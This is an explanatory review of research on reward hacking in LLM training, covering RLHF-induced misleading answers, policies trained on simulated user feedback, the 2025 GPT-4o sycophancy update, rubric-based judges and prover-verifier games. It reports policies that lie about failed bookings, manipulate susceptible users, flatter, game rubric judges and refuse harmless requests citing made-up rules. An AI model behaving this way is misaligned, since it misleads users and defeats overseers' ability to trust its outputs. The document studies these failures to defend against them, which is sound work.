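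Gupta, Fluri and colleagues argue that claims about how a model behaves need different evidence from claims about what causes the behaviour. By that standard, Wen and colleagues have good evidence about behaviour, since these policies misled these evaluators more often after training. Their training run on true correctness also supports the causal claim that the flawed rewards were responsible. Showing that standard RLHF produces the effect would require a pipeline without these faults, which neither half of the experiment had. The QuALITY half used human feedback, but most of the story was missing. The programming half had less serious faults, but its reward was a hand-written rule. It is better evidence of what happens when developers reward programs for passing a few easy tests, which is a realistic mistake.

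The critique doesn't establish that standard RLHF is safe in this respect, either. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and didn't ask people to judge the results. They explain that each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days and that their academic computing budget was tight. They consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models, and believe that optimising for users' approval has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. They question whether feedback from paid annotators has the same effect.

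A rise in correctness doesn't rule out sophistry, because the remaining wrong answers could still become more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as it did with the full story, and the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the same kind of reward model. Out of 100 answers, users would accept about 20 wrong ones instead of 24, but they would catch only about 30% of the wrong answers, down from 53%. A developer who tracked only reward and correctness would miss that the remaining errors had become harder to catch.

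No one appears to have published a repeat of the human evaluation, either with the original setup or with the faults fixed. The closest later results measure something slightly different. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's responses before and after RLHF and reports that the share with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a test called Marketplace: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). On a test of political neutrality, all four rose by smaller amounts, between 4.1% and 9.8%.

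These results also suggest that training can raise approval while making answers more misleading. But a response can be right or wrong whether or not it contains weasel words, so the figures don't measure how many wrong answers an evaluator would accept.

A direct test would be to give both the policy and the reward model the full story during training, then ask people to judge the policy's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training. Chandna and colleagues have already published the training code. The original human study took 150 hours, so many research groups could repeat it on the corrected policy.

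## What happens when users' approval is the target?

Models trained for users' approval learn to agree with people and reassure them, and in one simulation a model also learned to lie about what it had done. The evidence from real products is less clear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and votes on a popular ranking site favour certain styles of writing. These cases show that people reward agreement or style, but not whether they also accepted more false answers.

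### How users differ from paid annotators

A paid annotator typically follows written instructions to compare two answers to someone else's question, while a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one reply in their own conversation. People often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, so unless they look it up, their rating can only reflect how the reply seemed. Users probably check facts less often than annotators do, though that is a guess. A thumbs-up may also mean that the user agreed with the reply or felt better after reading it.

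User feedback is attractive to developers because it is free and tracks what keeps customers happy. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also lets the policy adapt to the person rating it. A policy usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in their messages, so the policy can learn to treat different users differently.

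### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers took the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the policy on them with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs only good and bad examples instead of comparisons. They then repeated the process with the new policy. They used four settings:

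| Setting | What the policy learned to do | What the ratings rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it | Agreement |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Agreement |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it | Misleading omission |
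| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it | Falsehood and evasion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking case is the clearest example of a falsehood earning a reward. The simulated user couldn't see the tool's error message and tended to give a bad rating if the policy mentioned it, much like the rater in Lang and colleagues' failed-installation example. A real traveller would probably rate the conversation before discovering that they had no ticket.

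At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, since many people would prefer a hard truth, so they made most users give sensible feedback and only a minority reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Each conversation began with background on the user, which described susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The policy also did this when the background used different cues and didn't call anyone gullible.

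To see why a small minority is enough, suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of sound advice. A policy that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, but one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100%. The other users' feedback doesn't discourage this, because they still get sound advice. A developer watching the average would see a small improvement.

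Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. The policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original model.

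The second remedy was to have an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. Different versions gave the judge a simple instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and another used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the therapy-style and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful by learning from borderline ones. In the booking setting, the policy stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, such as by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The judge was less likely to catch this, and a user probably would be too.

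Williams and colleagues acknowledge that no real people took part. They also wrote the prompts that determined what the simulated users liked, so it isn't surprising that a policy rated by users who like agreement learned to agree. It is more informative that the policy singled out a small minority of users and that the filters missed so much, since both results depend less on how common such users are in real life. The researchers also found a significant increase in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

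Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, went further and trained a policy with a reward designed to favour wrong answers. The policy received +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for sounding certain. Sahoo tested whether this would also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On 1,000 ordinary exam questions, the average gap between the two rose from 9.7 to 10.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so "collapse" is much too strong a word. Because the reward itself favoured wrong answers, the experiment can't show whether real users favour them.

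### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

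OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The second, from 2 May, is more specific. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data.

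According to OpenAI's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, an honest reply might score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 20% of the total and the main signal for the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. A second change that favours flattery just as much would also be harmless alone, but together the two would count for 40%, and the flattering reply would win by 0.72 to 0.64.

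OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. That test was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied largely on ratings, preferences and usage, and so shared the weakness of the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

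Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and be willing to block a release over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes would mostly help OpenAI catch a bad model after training. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to change the training itself and how it collects and uses feedback, but gave few details.

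The episode is good evidence that a widely used model became too agreeable, but weaker evidence of why. OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolated the new signal's effect. Neither account reports whether the model gave more wrong answers. Validating someone's mistaken doubts can involve saying false things, but OpenAI described a reward for agreement and comfort.

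### How much style moves votes

Chatbot Arena, the voting site that supplied the comparisons for one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, offers a way to estimate how much users care about style. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind the site, added four features of style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄))).

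Here s is a model's score, each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and γ is the weight of that feature. For length, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum, then normalised the values. A difference of 40 tokens against 20 therefore counts for much more than 520 against 500.

Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit advantage in length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in all three kinds of formatting would raise it to about 52%.

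These effects are small for a single vote but matter in a close ranking. After adjusting for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful reasoning, so the adjustment may also remove some real quality.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added tone and emoji to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from better models also writing more cheerful answers, since tone had far less weight than length once the formula accounted for which model wrote each answer. Emoji had almost no effect.

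Nobody checked whether the winning answers were correct, so these estimates show only that style and votes are correlated. But they suggest that a reward model trained on such votes would learn to favour long answers. Liu and colleagues found, using three styles of answer, that a reward model with that preference can score a long wrong answer above a short right one.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", not the model it released to the public. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Meta's materials described this version as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the version's contests with other models. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as consistently longer and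 more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" for human preference. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

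The fall from 2nd to 32nd somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because neighbouring models often had very close scores. Length and formatting don't seem to explain most of the difference, since adjusting for them moved the experimental version only from 2nd to 5th. Its rank also dropped when LMArena adjusted for tone and emoji too, but voters may have liked other things about its personality or found it more helpful. The dispute shows that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but nobody compared the two versions' accuracy on the voters' questions, so we don't know whether the tuned version gave voters more false answers.

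Developers can also use the votes to choose between models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists more than a dozen unreleased variants on the site that identified themselves as Meta's. The list doesn't show how Meta used the results. But a developer who tests many variants and publishes the one with the most votes is doing best-of-n with voters as the scorer, and will tend to end up with whatever voters like, even without a reward model.

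### A reward for changing people's minds

Unlike these cases, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both how people reacted and whether the answers were true, although the target was persuasion rather than approval. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that were trying to change their minds, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. GPT-4o then counted the models' factual claims, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of those claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

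The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn (best-of-n), rather than for reinforcement learning. With two Llama models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations instead raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, with no significant gain in persuasion. With commercial models, the reward model increased persuasion by only about 0.6 points on average.

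In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to be persuasive. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments. Separate groups of US participants, 835 people in total, read texts from each stage. Imitation increased the change in attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but the preference stage added only 0.03, which was not significant. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the imitation data, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The study was not preregistered and did not measure accuracy, so it shows only that training can increase persuasion.

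Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest why accuracy fell. The most persuasive instruction told the model to use facts and evidence. Models generally persuaded people more when they made more factual claims, but they were also less accurate. When GPT-4o's March 2025 version followed that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccurate claims themselves may not have made the models more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but this test is weak because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

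The number of claims can't fully explain the reward model's effect on persuasion, so the model must also have been selecting for something else. Across the different instructions, each additional claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect.

Falsehoods therefore look more like a by-product here than something the scorer rewarded directly, but people still encountered more of them. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one on average overall.

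## Do reasoning judges and written rubrics close the gap?

Reasoning judges and rubrics close part of the gap. A stronger judge gives much less credit for things an answer doesn't contain, and a rubric specifies what to look for. But policies have learned to fool reasoning judges. A policy can also raise its rubric score while its answers get worse, because most rubrics list what an answer should include and contain little about errors.

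### Similar agreement, opposite results

Judges that write out their reasoning do better on fixed tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges also produce better policies. The gold judge, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (error)²/81, so a score that was off by 3 received about 0.89.

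The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges. They also measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 fixed examples, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
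| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |

With every non-reasoning judge, the policies ended up with nearly perfect scores from that judge while their gold scores fell, which is ordinary overoptimisation. This happened even with the 14B judge that used rubrics, which had higher agreement than the 4B reasoning judge. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

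With the reasoning judges that had imitated the gold judge, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

### A gold judge with the same blind spot

Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 outputs from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy consistently refused harmless requests, cited rules it had made up and added text that assessed its own refusal as correct. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about text written to win a high score. The researchers tried several stronger warnings, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

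They also fooled a second judge, GPT-4.1, on Arena-Hard, a widely used test in which an LLM compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but it scored only 39.1% on the test's hard technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost the same as o3. Its outputs included made-up requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's.

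Arena-Hard uses different prompts and a different way of judging, so the policies had learned something that worked well beyond their training. But both judges are OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses. The result doesn't show that a judge from another company would have made the same mistake.

A gold judge that shares the training judge's blind spot will count wrong answers that exploit it as correct. Suppose training lowers the share of right answers from 60% to 40% and raises the share of these wrong answers from 1% to 50%. A gold judge that makes no mistakes would report a fall in accuracy from 60% to 40%, while one that errs only on the blind-spot answers would report a rise from 61% to 90%.

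This may also explain the table. The policy exploits whatever mistakes the training judge makes, so its gold score depends on whether the gold judge makes the same mistakes. A judge that has learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning is more likely to share them. Liu and colleagues instead stress that the reasoning gives the smaller judge more detailed supervision. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

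A falling gold score is therefore better evidence than a rising one. If the gold score falls while the training reward rises, at least one of the two judges is wrong about the new outputs, and the developer knows to investigate. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to produce outputs that both judges overrate.

These outputs wouldn't fool a person, and they aren't factual errors. The gold judge's instructions put following the user's request first, ahead of helpfulness and accuracy, so its score measured general quality. A refusal to write an essay has almost none of that quality, but it doesn't necessarily contain a factual error.

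### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric breaks general quality into parts that a judge can check one at a time. In the usual version, the judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or unmet (s = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Suppose someone asks why haemoglobin often falls during pregnancy, and the rubric has four criteria:

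| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains that blood plasma increases more than red cells | 5 | Met | Met |
| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | 3 | Unmet | Unmet (lists two) |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | Unmet | Met |
| Contains no medically incorrect statements | 2 | Met | Unmet |

A careful judge gives each answer 7 of 12 points, or 0.58. A careless judge that accepts two symptoms as three gives the long answer 10 of 12, or 0.83, so training favours that answer even though it contains a false statement. If the judge is careful but the rubric lacks the last criterion, the short answer gets 5 of 10 points and the long one gets 7 of 10. Training again favours the long answer, although the judge made no mistake.

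### Credit for criteria that aren't met

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward came from one of two LLM judges, which they call verifiers, although neither was trained as one. They compared both judges with a reference panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of both.

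To track careless marking, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge credits new criteria worth 100 points and all three panel members reject 39 of those points, the rate is 39%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge much as the smaller one did.

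The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, as with the two symptoms in the example. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. A policy can earn this kind of credit with vague, relevant-sounding text.

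The panel can also be wrong. Human experts marked about 3,200 criteria per subject, and the strong judge and the panel members matched them about equally well, each scoring around 80 out of 100. When the panel rejects something that the strong judge accepts, the panel may sometimes be mistaken, so the exploitation rates for the strong judge are less certain than those for the weak one.

Running three judges at every checkpoint is also expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tried a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. The gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped shrinking at about the point where that reward peaked. It can therefore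 help in deciding when to stop training, but only by the rubric's standards.

### What rubrics leave out

Even with the strong judge, the rubric itself caused trouble. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers 85.8% of the time when it used the rubrics. When the same three models compared the answers without rubrics, they preferred the original policy's answers 78.4% of the time. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

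| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including facts, disclaimers or a certain style. Another 8.6% was for avoiding faults, of which 3.6 percentage points were for being correct. It is much easier to list five facts that belong in an answer than every false statement that might appear in it. Lambert's rubric for the museum curator had the same weakness.

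The biggest loss was in conciseness, as answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The evidence on accuracy is more mixed than the fall from 4.85 to 4.00 suggests, because the rating scale counts errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. An answer nearly three times as long will usually contain more errors even if each claim is just as likely to be true. This seems to be roughly what happened, since for a given question, answers that met more of the criteria on what to include had more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but about the same share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The trained policy also met slightly more of the criteria that explicitly required correctness, 39.1% by weight compared with 36.2%.

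More errors still make an answer worse, especially in medicine, but making more errors is different from learning to argue for false conclusions. The panel also had instructions to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer without any. That is sensible, but it makes the preference for the original answers less surprising. Nobody asked doctors or patients which answers they preferred.

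A separate test may not reveal the problem. The policy trained with the strong judge improved from 0.214 to 0.316 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. But when the panel rated its HealthBench answers without the rubrics, it scored them slightly worse overall than the original policy's (4.41 vs. 4.64) and less factually correct (4.36 vs. 4.78). The losses were smaller on HealthBench, possibly because it gives more weight (22.5%) to avoiding faults.

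### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding one. A Qwen judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing or praise for itself. The researchers could then follow the score without the bonus, which they call the clean reward. (It is clean only of the planted bias, since the first judge has biases of its own.)

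They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each of the four biases on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the clean reward levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never adopted the feature, probably because it rarely produced it at the start.

The policy began exploiting the bias anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the run. It started sooner when the feature it exploited was more common in good answers than in poor ones early in training. On the instruction-following task, for example, the odds of finding the chosen words were 1.09 times as high in good answers as in poor ones, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. Legitimate rewards therefore seem to matter too, though Lyu and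 colleagues' exposure measure leaves them out. When training rewards good answers, the features that often accompany them also spread. The relationship is only suggestive because there were just six runs.

The self-praise bonus substantially hurt the policy's performance on the tasks it had trained for. Training on medical questions without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard scores often didn't reflect such losses. After instruction-following training with the bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without it, yet its Arena-Hard score was higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's own judge rewarded what the policy had learned.

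They also built an LLM agent that reads the training logs to find when exploitation begins. It sees the answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. Its best version compared early and late answers and placed the onset within 20 steps on average, except in one run where the change was very gradual and it was off by 82 steps. Comparing answers helps because a style that looks normal in one answer is much easier to notice when it appears in all of them. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases.

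### Changing the criteria at every step

If a policy exploits a rubric because its criteria never change, one remedy is to vary which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them fairly.

Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change which answer is ahead on average. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation of the lead is √(0.25 × 36) = 3 for the first answer and √(0.25 × 6) ≈ 1.2 for the second. Dropout makes the reward noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion, which should slow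 the policy in learning a trick that satisfies only that criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini served as the judge for training Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on questions from a different source than the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter policy without dropout, both scores on medical questions rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

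| 8B policy | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average gap between the two judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical, 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even with 50% dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Peak scores barely differed with and without dropout, so a developer could get most of the same benefit by running the gold judge occasionally and stopping at the best checkpoint. On medical questions, the peak without dropout was higher than the later average with it. Dropout mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training. It also requires no extra grading, because the judge already grades every criterion at once.

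Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the effect of dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes both 50% of the time, and this raised the gold scores further at every model size. But dropping too many criteria is harmful. At a 60% dropout rate, the late gold score on medical questions was half a point lower than with no dropout.

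Yang and colleagues argue that a gold judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole curve but couldn't bend it downwards. They acknowledge that a gold judge's errors might change as the policy does. This happened in Liu and colleagues' study, although there the errors raised the gold score. Yang and colleagues also used only one gold judge and one run per setting. Their gold judge grades against rubrics too, so it can show that the policy earned credit for unmet criteria, but not that the rubrics left something out. Dropout can't fix such omissions, since it only removes criteria at random. The gains were largest on criteria that require substance, such as medical accuracy and completeness, but the scores combine these, so they don't show how much accuracy improved.

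### Would a stronger judge be enough?

Much of the problem seems to come from using cheap, weak judges. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the strong judge eliminated most of the mistaken credit and kept the rest from growing. It also reduced the drop in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95. Developers use weak judges largely because a judge has to grade every answer at every step, and Yang and colleagues put the cost of their gold judge at 20 times that of their training judge. Cost will matter less as strong models get cheaper.

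But the strong judge in those runs was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that gave top marks to made-up refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Those refusals increased sharply only after 700 or more steps, while Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs lasted about 475. Step sizes and prompts differed between the two experiments, so longer training may not explain the different results. Still, a low exploitation rate in a short run is weak evidence that a judge will resist exploitation in a long one.

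An incomplete rubric remains incomplete even if a stronger judge applies it more faithfully. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to correctness, adding penalties for known faults and updating the rubric as the policy changes as next steps, but they tested none of these. Even with these changes, a judge applying the criterion "contains no medically incorrect statements" would have to know which statements are incorrect.

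Using judges from several companies helps if they make different mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their panel for this reason, but they don't rule out mistakes that the panel shares with the training judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading the outputs revealed what two LLM judges had missed. One false sentence in a long medical answer would be much harder to catch that way.

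## Can a verifier be trained to reject convincing wrong answers?

A verifier can learn to reject many convincing wrong answers, provided its developers know which answers are right and keep training it on the wrong ones it accepts. OpenAI did this with grade-school mathematics in 2024, and DeepSeek did something similar with competition proofs in 2025. Without such training, language models vary widely in how well they grade proofs. On one set of flawed solutions, the best accepted at most 14%, while a widely used model accepted more than 80%. Wording doesn't affect formal proof checkers, but they can't check whether a theorem is the one somebody meant to prove.

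### A game between a prover and a verifier

In the overoptimisation experiments, the policy learned to exploit a scorer's mistakes, and its answers got worse. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used the same process to improve the scorer. Their policy, which they call the prover, writes out solutions to grade-school maths problems. The verifier is a much smaller model that reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

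In each round of the game, the verifier trains first, on pairs of solutions to half of the problems. The "chosen" solution in each pair is the one with the correct final answer. The prover then trains on the other half of the problems with PPO, and its prompt randomly assigns it a helpful or sneaky role. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

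Both models then return to their original parameters for the next round. Only the verifier's training data changes, and it now includes solutions from the previous rounds' provers. The new verifier therefore learns from the tricks that fooled the old one, and the sneaky prover has to find different ones.

The tricks got subtler. One early sneaky solution to a problem about lemonade sales discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one concerned two flatmates splitting the cost of painting rooms that total 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake was to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each flatmate $100 instead of $75.

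### What the game would guarantee in theory

The training aims to produce checkable solutions, which Kirchner and colleagues define by two properties. Completeness means that, for every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Completeness is needed because a verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Soundness is much stricter than a low false positive rate on a fixed test, because it includes wrong solutions chosen to fool the verifier.

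In this game, the verifier commits to a way of scoring, knowing that the provers will respond as well as they can. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form part of such an equilibrium. The main idea is that if the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by submitting it, so the players wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

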